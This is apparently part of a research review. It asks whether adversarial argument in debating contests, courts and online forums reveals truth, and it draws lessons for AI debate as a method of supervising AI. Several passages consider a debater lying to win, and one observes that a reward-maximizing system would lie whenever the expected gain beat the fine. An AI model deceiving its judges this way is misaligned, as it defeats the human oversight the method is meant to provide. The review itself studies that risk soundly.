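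There is less evidence about political bias. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis on parliamentary debating, found signs of it in tournament results and in a survey of what people in debating believed about judges. But *Absolute Metrics and Ranking at Swiss Tournaments* mentions a companion study that investigated allegations of bias in speakers' marks and found them baseless. Marks in early rounds differ from votes in knock-out rounds, so Falkenstien could also be right.

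### Debaters convince themselves

Because debaters are assigned sides at random, researchers can study how arguing a position affects the person arguing it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two in person and two online. The debaters argued 19 motions and answered questions before the tournament, after the 15 minutes of preparation and after each debate.

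Schwardmann and colleagues used three measures. The first was belief in facts that would help one side. For the motion regretting freedom of movement, for example, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's border-free Schengen area did the UK more harm than good. The second was confidence that the government side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Because this question was about other debates, it left out debaters' confidence in their own ability. The third was how debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion. Debaters had a reason to answer the first two honestly, because accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

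Before the tournament, debaters for and against the motion held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, those for the motion rated facts that helped their side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than those against it did. The gap in confidence was about 6 points, and each of these gaps was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in donations was tiny and could have been due to chance.

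An hour of debate didn't bring the two sides together. The gap on facts narrowed to about 5 points and the gap in confidence widened slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Schwardmann and colleagues had about a four in five chance of detecting a halving of the gap on facts, so they could have missed a smaller effect. Most of that gap remained at the end of the tournament. The debaters had been listening, though, because in the online tournaments the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

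Disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters did shrink, with their political leanings moving their estimates of the facts by 4.6 points before the debate and 1.4 afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this was because many people were arguing against their own politics, so the debate didn't reinforce those views. Debaters learned from each other except on the point they had to defend, which fits Mill's idea that the person who benefits from a heated discussion is the bystander.

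Experience helped only a little. The gap on facts was less than half as large among debaters with more years of practice, but the gap in confidence was the same. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Judges at the online tournaments predicted the effect rather well, so debaters showed the bias even though people in their own community knew about it.

Schwardmann and colleagues also compared each debater's marks across rounds. Debaters scored slightly higher when the side they drew happened to fit their beliefs from before the tournament. The evidence is weak, because the result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the effect is real, believing a case may make a speaker more convincing, or debaters may simply have more to say for a side they already believe.

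Both explanations matter for experiments in which people argue for known falsehoods. If belief helps, the honest side has a small advantage that doesn't depend on how easy lies are to refute. But someone assigned the false side may start to believe it within 15 minutes, and would then show fewer signs of lying. Coming to believe the false side is presumably much harder for a debater who knows the correct answer for certain.

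### Winning an audience

Intelligence Squared is an American series of public debates between experts. Each side has two or three speakers, who give opening statements, answer questions for about half an hour and then give closing statements. The audience votes for, against or undecided before the debate and again afterwards. The side whose share of the vote rises by more percentage points wins.

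Suppose 25% of the audience support a motion before the debate, 55% oppose it and 20% are undecided. Afterwards, 42% support it and 56% oppose it. The supporters win because they gained 17 points and their opponents gained one, even though most of the audience still opposes the motion.

This rule partly separates the debate's effect from the audience's prior views. It also puts a popular view at a disadvantage, because a side that starts with 80% can't gain more than 20 points. If most of the audience starts with the right answer, the wrong side has more people to win over and can win the debate even though most people still hold the right answer.

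In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Zhang, Kumar and colleagues studied how the winners argued in 108 of these debates. They treated the words that most distinguished each side's opening statements as that side's prepared points. They then looked for new points that one side raised during the discussion and the other side took up.

Both sides talked less about their prepared points once the discussion began. Winners seemed to drop theirs slightly more, though this could be chance. The clearer difference was that winners took up more of the new points their opponents raised, usually to attack them. In a sample that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, opponents challenged 26 of the 37 usable points.

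A model using only these patterns predicted the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one using counts of laughter and applause. The number of words each side spoke did not help predict the winner. This suggests that audiences like to see speakers answer each other, which is encouraging if rebuttal is meant to expose falsehoods. But a side with the better case may find more to attack, and a skilled speaker may attack more whatever the case. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right.

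### What makes an argument "stronger"?

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate content from style in 118 Intelligence Squared debates. A model that used only linguistic features, such as pronouns, emotional words, hedges and the way speakers responded to each other, correctly predicted the winner of 78 debates (66%). A model that also estimated how strong each side's topics were got 87 right (74%).

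The model divided each debate into about 14 topics and, without human ratings of their strength, labelled each one strong or weak for each side. It chose the labels that best fitted its scoring rule, which it had learned from how winners and losers talked in other debates. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, it rated the execution of innocent people as a strong topic for the abolitionists.

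The model inferred a topic's strength from wording and results. Strong topics tended to go with the word "we" and negative language, and weak ones with "you" and joyful language. If good speakers choose certain words whatever the topic, the model could attribute the effect of their style to the topic's strength. The 74% was also the best result from several versions of the model, the lowest of which scored 68%, although Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions' starting assumptions.

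A second test avoids some of this circularity. Three people read arguments from 20 of the debates without knowing who had won. Of the topics they found coherent, they rated 44% as strong for the winning side and 30% for the losing side. All three found more strong topics among the winners. This is the study's best evidence that audiences respond to something besides delivery, because the readers never saw the speakers.

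Even so, the readers often disagreed about which topics were strong (their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also read the arguments in the debaters' own words, so a good speaker's wording could have made a middling point seem strong.

A strong argument need not have a true conclusion, as with Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for a final exam. Some claims in these debates are easy to check. For example, a reader could look for the source of one death penalty opponent's claim that 4.1% of people sentenced to death are innocent. But a reader can't look up the right answer on whether to abolish the death penalty. Wang and colleagues therefore have some evidence that both convincing content and convincing style win debates, but their debates can't show that true content wins.

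### A $100,000 debate about COVID-19

The debates so far were short, and the judges had little at stake. A much longer one was about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or passed to people from animals. *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the debate and how it came about. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probability of disputed claims by assigning a number to each piece of evidence. Rootclaim favoured a laboratory leak and offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted the bet after studying the question in his spare time.

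The debaters agreed on two judges with doctorates, one with a background in bacteriology and immunology and the other in applied mathematics, including the mathematics of viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of the three sessions, both sides had an hour and a half to present their case, and the judges and debaters then asked questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place in the genetics session.

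Some disputes depended on a point that a judge could check. Wilf cited a report of 92 suspicious cases of pneumonia from before the first known infections at a market in Wuhan. Miller answered that the World Health Organization had investigated those cases, including by testing samples, and found that none was COVID. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work this way, with one side making a specific claim and the other finding the fact that contradicts it.

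Other disputes depended on an assumption. Miller argued that infections doubled every three and a half days, so an outbreak that began a month earlier would have caused about 256 times as many cases as doctors saw. Wilf replied that the virus might have spread more slowly at first. The judges also had to decide, with no reference to consult, whether it would be odder for a natural outbreak to start in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory or for a leaked virus to turn up first at a market that sold wild animals.

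The judges decided in favour of an animal origin. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf blamed how they combined the two sides' numbers. He said that Rootclaim had been generous to the other hypothesis and avoided extreme probabilities, while Miller had not. In his account, when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they settled on something like an average, which favoured the side with the more extreme figures.

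As an invented example, suppose one side honestly puts the odds at ten to one for a leak and the other claims a million to one against. Averaging the exponents gives about 316 to one against, so a judge who splits the difference this way rewards exaggeration. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* reports that Miller hadn't meant his most extreme odds seriously, and includes an apology for having presented them as if he partly had.

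Wilf may be right about the danger but wrong about why he lost, since losers often blame the judges. In tournament feedback described in *Monash Debating Review*, teams that came first almost always praised their judges, and teams that came last most often gave them the lowest possible rating.

The origin of the virus is still in dispute, so the verdict can't show whether truth won. Columbia Journalism Review notes that commentators had no decisive new evidence for the leak theory when they turned on the press for dismissing it. Miller had expected about an 80% chance of winning over each judge, and he reckoned that he had only a 4% chance of losing both if their decisions were independent. But both judges heard the same arguments, so a persuasive mistake could easily have misled them both.

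Practice at debating probably doesn't explain the result. Miller told Astral Codex Ten that he had never debated before and that his greatest fear was choking. He had an answer ready for most of what his opponents raised, which could be because he was right or because he had prepared more thoroughly. The two judges depended on the debaters for much of their evidence, so they would have had trouble telling the difference.

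## Courts: do opposing advocates bring out the facts?

Jurors depend on the two sides for evidence even more than the judges of the COVID-19 debate did. Under the adversarial procedure used in American and English criminal trials, the prosecution and the defence each gather evidence, call witnesses and question the other side's witnesses, while the jurors mostly listen. Much of continental Europe uses inquisitorial procedure, in which the court itself gathers the evidence and a trial judge does most of the questioning.

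Supporters of adversarial procedure say that lawyers who want to win will find facts that a neutral official would miss. This claim is hard to test against trial records, even with centuries of them, because in most cases nobody learns the correct verdict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note the same difficulty in research on AI tools for courts. Researchers can check a prediction that a released prisoner will reoffend, but they have no comparable way to check whether a legal ruling was correct.

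"Correct" also has two meanings here. A verdict can follow the law given the evidence, or it can match what happened. A jury that acquits a guilty person because the evidence is weak is correct in the first sense but not the second. In debate as a way of supervising AI, a known answer is correct in the second sense, so by that standard the acquittal counts as a mistake.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

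The trial judge sees the same trial as the jury, so researchers can compare their opinions. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went to juries in the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004) repeated the exercise with about 300 serious cases from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The judges wrote down their own verdicts before they heard the jury's.

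In trials without a hung jury, the judge and jury agreed 80% of the time in the older study and 77% in the newer one. But judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated.

The statistician Bruce Spencer worked out what such figures imply about accuracy. In the simplest version of the method that Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, describes, the trial judge and the jury are each right with the same probability *p*, and they make their mistakes independently. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

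*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77.

The solution is *p* = 0.87. Both are then right in about 75% of trials and both wrong in about 2%, which adds up to the observed 77%. At that accuracy, about one jury verdict in eight would be wrong. (The equation's second solution, 0.13, would make juries much worse than a coin flip.)

Spencer argues that this estimate probably overstates juries' accuracy. If trial judges are ten percentage points more accurate than juries, for example, the estimate falls to 82%. Shared mistakes also inflate it. A witness who lies well may fool both the trial judge and the jury, and the formula counts their agreement as evidence that both are right. If the two always agreed, the formula would put their accuracy at 100%, even if lies had fooled both in a fifth of the trials. Using agreement between judges of AI debates to measure their accuracy would have the same weakness.

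To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer used a more elaborate model that also drew on how strong the trial judge and the jurors thought the evidence was. For every 100 defendants in the newer study, one version of the model gives roughly these numbers:

| | Jury convicts | Jury acquits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 62 | 10 | 72 |
| Not guilty | 7 | 21 | 28 |

On these figures, the prosecution wins 86% of the cases where it is right and 25% of those where it is wrong. Juries reach the correct verdict 83% of the time. A jury that convicted everyone would be right 72% of the time, because prosecutors mostly bring strong cases, so the trial itself adds about 11 percentage points to accuracy.

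The estimates are rough. The 25% estimate has a standard error of 7 points, and the model does not account for strong but misleading evidence that could have fooled everyone. Spencer also warns against applying the results to other courts. Even within the study, agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix.

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury had usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to juries wanting stronger evidence to convict, and found little sign that complicated evidence confused them. Farrell and Givelber used data from the same courts but found that both legal and extralegal factors affected the decisions of judges and juries.

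Judges and juries disagreed much more often in close cases. In part of Kalven and Zeisel's data, they agreed in 91% of the cases the trial judge called clear and 59% of those the judge called close. The newer study provides little evidence about highly complex cases, because trial judges put only 13 in that category. They agreed with the jury in seven of them. Ordinary criminal trials are therefore a poor place to test whether long or technical arguments favour the wrong side.

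### Counting the innocent

New evidence sometimes shows that a jury was wrong. According to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, the American registry of exonerations lists 3,797 people whom courts or officials have cleared since 1989 after new evidence of their innocence emerged. On average, they had spent more than nine years in prison.

We can't calculate an error rate from this number because it probably leaves out most wrongly convicted people. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains that American appeals generally deal with procedural errors and rarely clear anyone. An exoneration usually requires compelling new evidence, which someone has to look for.

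People look hardest for wrongful convictions when the prisoner may be executed, a fact that Samuel Gross and colleagues used in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (2014). American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) had been cleared by the end of that period. But many of the others had left death row because a court reduced their sentence to life in prison, and after that lawyers and courts gave their cases much less attention.

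Gross and colleagues therefore estimated what share would have been cleared if everyone had remained under threat of execution. Their estimate was 4.1%, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%. They consider it conservative, since some innocent people would never be cleared however long they waited. A death penalty opponent quoted the 4.1% figure in one of the Intelligence Squared debates.

Spencer's model implies that about 10% of convicted defendants were innocent. The two figures are compatible because they cover different crimes and courts, and Spencer's model may count someone as not guilty when the evidence was merely weak. Neither figure measures how accurate trials would be without opposing advocates.

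The causes of wrongful convictions suggest that advocates often lacked the means to expose a falsehood. *European exonerations* examined 144 cases and found false confessions in 35%, false accusations or perjury in 33%, misleading forensic evidence in 25% and mistaken eyewitnesses in 24%, with some cases involving several of these. A defence lawyer who suspects that a confession is false still needs a fact that contradicts it. Many European courts use inquisitorial procedure, so false evidence can lead to a wrongful conviction even without a contest between lawyers.

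### A preference for acquittal

Criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one, so they require the prosecution to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt rather than trying to minimise the number of wrong verdicts. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which 106 trial judges put this standard at an average probability of guilt of 89%, while 25 jurors put it at 79%.

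Suppose each of 100 defendants has an 80% chance of being guilty, and jurors convict only if they are at least 90% sure of guilt. They acquit everyone and make about 80 mistakes, whereas convicting everyone would have produced about 20. Yet the jurors may have weighed the evidence perfectly, and the lawyers may have brought out every available fact.

A debate judge picks the answer that seems more likely, so some errors that courts accept on purpose wouldn't occur in a debate. For the same reason, a change that reduces wrongful convictions may not make verdicts more accurate. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska emphasised this point in a critique of the best-known experiments on adversarial procedure.

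### The same facts from one speaker or two

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind ran the first of these experiments in 1972. Damaska describes the method in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). Students heard 50 facts about a bar fight in which one man had responded to an attack with force, and decided whether he had acted in lawful self-defence. Half of the facts favoured him. In the adversarial version, one student read out the facts for the prosecution and another those for the defence. In the other version, a single student read out both sets. The researchers had led half of the students judging the case to expect that the man was guilty.

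Deciders who did not expect guilt reached similar verdicts whether one person or two presented the facts. Those who expected guilt convicted more often when one person read everything out. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the facts against the man. The information was the same in both versions, but having two speakers seems to have helped them wait for the other side.

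This is mildly encouraging for debate, since judges often have a prior belief. But Damaska pointed out that the experiment didn't test accuracy. The students were told fifty facts and had no reason to doubt any of them, so the experiment resembled closing speeches more than the questioning of witnesses. There was also no correct verdict to compare theirs with, so the students who stuck to their expectation of guilt may have been right.

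Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisan lawyers search harder. They had 104 law students prepare a similar case by buying facts, each costing more than the last. Some students represented one of the men and expected to earn more if he won. Others were told to help the court reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable.

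Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, partisans who faced another partisan bought an average of 27.5 facts, while neutral students bought about 20. With a balanced or favourable case, partisans bought no more than neutral students did. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, paying advocates to win makes both of them search, but in this experiment the side that was ahead had little reason to keep searching.

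This made the evidence the court heard more evenly split than the facts of the case. When the facts split 25 to 75, the partisan with the weaker case bought about 27 facts, about 7 of them helpful to their side. The partisan with the stronger case bought 17, about 13 of them helpful. Both reported almost nothing that hurt their own side, so we would expect the court to hear about 7 facts for one side and 13 for the other, a split of 35 to 65. The actual split was 36 to 64. Neutral students reported facts in very nearly the original 25 to 75 split.

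Partisans therefore made a lopsided case look closer than it was. The extra search would be a useful correction if the facts that turned up first were unrepresentative, but otherwise it gave the weaker side too much credit. The court did not hear more facts in total than it did from neutral lawyers. The stronger side still had most of the evidence, so a judge who counted facts would have reached the same verdict, but one who needed to know how likely each answer was would have been misled.

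The students could only buy true facts. Real lawyers also prepare witnesses, and Damaska thought this did serious damage. A witness who talks to one side's lawyer before the trial may sense what the lawyer hopes to hear, fill gaps in memory to match, and later mistake the additions for real memories. In later simulations with students, people who watched a filmed fight and then spoke with a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony in favor of that lawyer's client.

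An inquisitorial trial judge has to read the file to ask useful questions, and so may form a theory of the case before the first witness speaks. The judge then tends to ask questions that follow that theory, and more easily accepts answers that fit it. In an adversarial trial, the judge or jury can stay undecided for longer but usually can't ask about anything neither side has mentioned. A debate judge who may question the debaters, as in Irving and Askell's second debate about theoretical computer science, partly avoids both problems.

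Michael Block and colleagues compared the two kinds of questioning directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), testing whether each brought out a damaging fact that one party to a dispute knew. Questioning by the decider worked better when the opponent knew nothing about the fact, but questioning by the opponent worked better when they had a hint of it. This makes sense, because an opponent who doesn't know what to look for is no better able to find it than the decider, while one with a lead has a strong reason to pursue it.

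The second situation is closer to AI debate, where each copy of a system would usually know what the other is hiding.

### Experts who may lie

Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins (2008) avoided the problem of not knowing the correct verdict by using math questions instead of trials. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, 324 students answered questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each question had two possible answers and a one-minute time limit. Students earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

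Some students worked alone. In the other groups, two students acted as experts, who saw the correct answer and told the rest to choose "a" or "b". One expert earned 50 cents for each listener who got the question right and lost 50 cents for each who got it wrong. The other expert's payments were reversed. The listeners knew about this arrangement but not which expert was which.

Boudreau and McCubbins then added safeguards. In some groups the experts paid a fine for lying. In others there was a chance that the experimenter would replace any lie with the truth before the listeners heard it. Finally, some experts could give reasons, with three turns each to argue and reply, and the listeners read a transcript. Here are the estimated effects compared with working alone:

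| Condition | Increase in the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Opposed experts, no safeguards | 14 points |
| 50% chance of correcting lies | 23 points |
| 50% chance of correcting lies, with a $1 fine if caught | 46 points |
| $1 fine for every lie | 51 points |
| $15 fine for every lie | 56 points |
| Opposed experts who exchange reasons | 43 to 44 points |

The 14-point gain could be due to chance, and it excludes the further 37 points by which listeners' chances improved when both experts happened to tell the truth. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition helps by itself, but most of that help came from experts who gave up a chance to mislead, which an expert trained to earn as much as possible would rarely do. Listeners assumed that two experts who agreed were honest, and they were nearly always right, because both experts lied in only two cases.

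The fines raise a similar doubt. Changing one listener's answer from right to wrong was worth $1 to a lying expert, who gained 50 cents instead of losing 50 cents. In a typical group of 11 listeners, an expert who fooled two of them therefore gained more than the $1 fine took away. Yet that fine increased the chance that an expert told the truth by about 41 percentage points, almost as much as a $15 fine did. The experts may have disliked being punished for lying, or expected the lie to fail. A system that only maximized its reward would lie under the $1 fine whenever it expected to fool more than one listener.

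Fines and corrections also require someone who knows the truth, and the people supervising an AI debate usually won't know it. Random checks on claims that people can verify may still deter some lies.

The condition with an exchange of reasons is the most like a debate, and its result is more encouraging. The expert who profited from wrong answers lied every time, so listeners always read two contradictory claims, yet they did much better than students working alone. In the Trento experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, senders could only report numbers, and judges who heard conflicting reports chose almost at random. Being able to read the arguments seems to explain the difference.

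Part of the gain may come from listeners attempting questions they would otherwise have skipped, because Boudreau and McCubbins counted a blank as a wrong answer. But listeners lost money for each wrong answer they gave, and their earnings also rose by about 13 cents per question. The honest experts didn't have to work out how to explain the answer, because they could choose from a short list of correct and incorrect reasons that the researchers had prepared.

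Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, compared students with low and high SAT mathematics scores. When two opposed experts only stated their answers, the low scorers still did worse than the high scorers. When the experts gave reasons, the gap closed, but students still did worse on hard questions than on easy ones. So argument made up for low ability more reliably than for hard questions, at least in mathematics, where a correct explanation is unusually easy to check.

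In a large number of experiments, including several national surveys, Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, found that describing a claim as testimony in court or before Congress rarely made it more persuasive. If the threat of punishment for perjury improves real verdicts, it probably does so by discouraging lies rather than by making jurors more likely to believe sworn testimony.

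### What a better lawyer changes

If the facts decided every case, it wouldn't matter who argued it. Comparing lawyers' results is usually misleading, because good lawyers can choose their clients, but some American courts assign lawyers to poor defendants more or less at random, which makes the comparison fairer.

In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer got a public defender, who works full-time for such clients. The court appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that public defenders' clients had a 19% lower conviction rate, were 62% less likely to receive a life sentence, and had a 24% shorter expected time in prison.

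Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same share should be guilty in each group. Suppose courts convict 80 of every 100 defendants with appointed lawyers (an invented number). A 19% reduction would bring this down to about 65. The true number of guilty people can't match both figures, so at least 15 outcomes across the two groups must be wrong. But we can't tell whether the better lawyers saved 15 innocent people, freed 15 guilty ones or did some of each.

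Anderson and Heaton attribute the difference to working conditions. Appointed lawyers earned little for preparing a case and worked alone, while public defenders worked in teams. The public defenders' advantage may therefore have come more from investigation and negotiation before the trial than from eloquence in front of a jury. That would be better for truth than jurors favoring the smoother speaker, although a thorough investigation can also help a guilty client.

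In *The Luck of the Draw* (2007), David Abrams and Albert Yoon found a smaller effect within the Las Vegas public defenders' office, which assigned serious cases at random. Clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience spent about 17% less time in prison than clients of a first-year lawyer. These lawyers worked for the same employer, so the result is stronger evidence that experience matters.

At the US Supreme Court, lawyers argue about the law before nine highly trained justices. Justice Harry Blackmun privately graded the lawyers' oral arguments for more than two decades. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) compared his grades with the justices' votes. Justices were more likely to support the side whose lawyer he had graded higher, even after allowing for their political leanings and other likely explanations.

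Blackmun may have given better grades to arguments he already agreed with, but that wouldn't easily explain why the grades also predicted his colleagues' votes. A stronger legal case is also easier to argue well, so the grades may partly measure the strength of the case. The study can't separate that from the quality of the advocacy, because nobody knows the right answer to most questions that reach the Supreme Court.

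In all three settings, more skilled advocates got better results for their side. This is a problem for courts, where one side can often afford a more skilled advocate than the other. But none of these studies can show whether skill helps a false case more than a true one, because the researchers didn't know which defendants were guilty or which legal arguments were correct.

### Experts on opposite sides

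When evidence is technical, each side may hire its own expert, who may then favour the side that pays. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same files on sex offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than the others did.

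The experts scored the same files with the same methods, and the researchers decided which side was supposedly paying each expert, so the experts' choice of client can't explain the difference. The gap was larger on a measure of psychopathic traits, which relies heavily on the assessor's judgment, than on one that mostly records facts such as age and past offences. Experts apparently favour the side paying them less when the scoring rules are clear.

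Arguing one side can also bias lawyers' own judgment. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2019), Spamann randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, they had become too optimistic about their side's chances. Schwardmann and colleagues found a similar effect in competitive debaters after 15 minutes of preparation. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on legal roles, argues that taking an adversarial role distorts both how people interpret evidence and what they believe about the case.

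As a result, two sincere experts can contradict each other. Jurors who look for signs of dishonesty will find none in either expert, so they would have to judge the science itself.

Jurors can also give too much weight to a witness's sincerity and confidence when nobody answers the testimony effectively. ASU Now's *Implicit bias* (2016) describes the case of Randall Dale Adams, whom a Texas jury sentenced to death for murdering a police officer. A psychiatrist, James Grigson, had told the jury that Adams would remain a menace if he lived. Publicity from a documentary led to a review of the case, and Adams left prison in 1989 after a court overturned his conviction. One case can't show how often this happens, but nobody in the courtroom could have checked Grigson's prediction at the time.

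*The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise bad testimony by pointing out what is wrong with it. Mock jurors read about a child abuse trial in which an expert relied on a study that was either sound or had a flaw, such as a missing control group. In some versions, a second expert responded. The response made jurors more sceptical of the first expert, but no better at telling the sound study from the flawed ones.

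Suppose jurors believe 70% of experts when nobody replies and 50% when somebody does, whether or not the experts are right. Replies then reduce belief in right and wrong experts equally, so they do more harm than good if most expert testimony is sound. In the terms of the worked example at the start, the gain from arguing the truth is zero with or without a reply.

This seems to conflict with Boudreau and McCubbins's result, where exchanging reasons helped a great deal. The most likely explanation is that their listeners could check a step in a mathematics problem, whereas few jurors know why a study needs a control group. If so, a rebuttal helps only when listeners can see for themselves that it is correct. Otherwise, they learn little more than that the experts disagree.

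### Cross-examination

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". A lawyer asks the other side's witness questions, usually leading ones, to expose lies, mistakes and gaps. Irving and colleagues expect an honest debater to expose a liar in much the same way.

But the same questions can make a truthful witness look unreliable. Damaska quotes the trial judge Marvin Frankel, who thought cross-examination was "equally lethal for heroes and villains". An honest witness may have forgotten the colour of a car or given a slightly different time to the police. A skilled lawyer can make such slips seem important even when they have nothing to do with the disputed point.

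Children are especially vulnerable to cross-examination. In *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened* (2003), Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne studied five- and six-year-olds who had visited a police station. The researchers knew what had happened there, so they could score the children's answers. Several months later, an interviewer questioned the children as if cross-examining them, suggesting that they were mistaken or unsure.

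Most of the children changed at least one answer, and many changed all of them. They gave up true answers as readily as false ones, so the questions were no better at exposing mistakes than at creating them. A jury that heard only the final answers could not have known which answers had been right the first time.

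## Online argument: can evidence outweigh what the audience already believes?

The children in Zajac and Hayne's study gave up true answers too easily. Adults with strong opinions may instead keep false beliefs whatever the evidence. In Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment, people rated evidence they disliked as weaker, but they were reading studies rather than following an argument.

Some websites record who persuaded whom in thousands of arguments, so researchers can check how much the audience's beliefs matter.

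### People who ask for a challenge

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters must explain their reasons in at least 500 characters and answer the people who challenge them. If a reply changes their view, they respond with the Greek letter delta and explain what changed. The forum had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

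Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, analysed 20,626 discussions from January 2013, when the forum opened, to summer 2015. They looked most closely at those with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster. About 70% of these posters awarded no delta, although they had all asked for counterarguments.

A delta shows that someone's view changed, but not that it became more accurate. One poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed they find comfortable, as long as they aren't reckless. One reply listed practical problems, such as how a court would decide who had caused an accident. Another described driving at 65 miles an hour and coming up behind a car doing 40, with barely time to react. The second reply won the delta, but it may have been the better argument or just the more vivid one.

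To find out what persuades people, Tan and colleagues paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one that answered the same post in similar words. A model that compared the replies' wording with the post's picked the successful one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Successful replies shared fewer content words with the post, perhaps because they raised points the poster hadn't considered. They were also longer and calmer, and included more links. The links suggest that evidence helps, although a linked source can be unreliable.

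The first two challengers were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often, but those who had already replied five times had almost no chance, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more replies won a delta. Posters who were easy to persuade had mostly given in by then, so the longest exchanges were with people who were unlikely to change their minds. This makes the result weaker evidence against debate, which relies on several rounds of argument.

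Posters who wrote "I" were more likely to change their minds than those who wrote "we", as were those whose posts were calm rather than excited. These signs are very weak, though. When Tan and colleagues showed people two posts and asked which poster had changed their mind, the guesses were no better than chance. Picking open-minded debate judges from how they write would probably be just as hard. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these patterns cause persuasion.

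### Voters who share a debater's politics

On the website debate.org, two users argued opposite sides of a question for up to five rounds, and other users voted. Voters gave three points for the more convincing arguments, two for the more reliable sources, and one each for better conduct and better spelling and grammar. They also recorded their position before and after the debate. Many had listed their politics and religion on their profiles.

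Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 of these debates. For political debates between a liberal and a conservative, they tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points. A model based only on the debaters' language was right 60% of the time, compared with 51% for always picking the more successful side. A model based only on which debater shared the voter's ideology was right 80% of the time, and adding language raised this to only 82%.

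The comparison is slightly biased against language. A model that uses only the text has to make the same prediction for every voter, so even a perfect one would have been right only 75% of the time. The model tested also used crude features, such as length, politeness and question marks, which don't measure whether an argument is sound.

Even so, 80% is striking, because the points are supposed to reward good arguing. If a prior belief were only a starting point, a conservative could say that the liberal had argued better and still disagree. These voters may have sincerely found their own side's arguments stronger. They could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have voted for their own side regardless of the arguments.

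Suppose 80% of voters support the debater who shares their ideology, and 70 of 100 voters are liberals. The liberal debater then wins by 62 votes to 38. If 70 of the voters are conservatives instead, the conservative debater wins the same debate by 62 votes to 38.

Sharing a voter's ideology seems to help a debater win points more than it helps change the voter's mind. Durmus and Cardie also studied voters whose position had shifted after debates about religion between an atheist and a Christian. A model based on which debater shared the voter's religious views identified the debater who had convinced them 65% of the time, as did a model based on two features of the debaters' language. Across all topics, the figures were 63% for shared beliefs and 61% for language. The comparison between winning points and changing minds is rough because the tests covered different voters and different ideologies.

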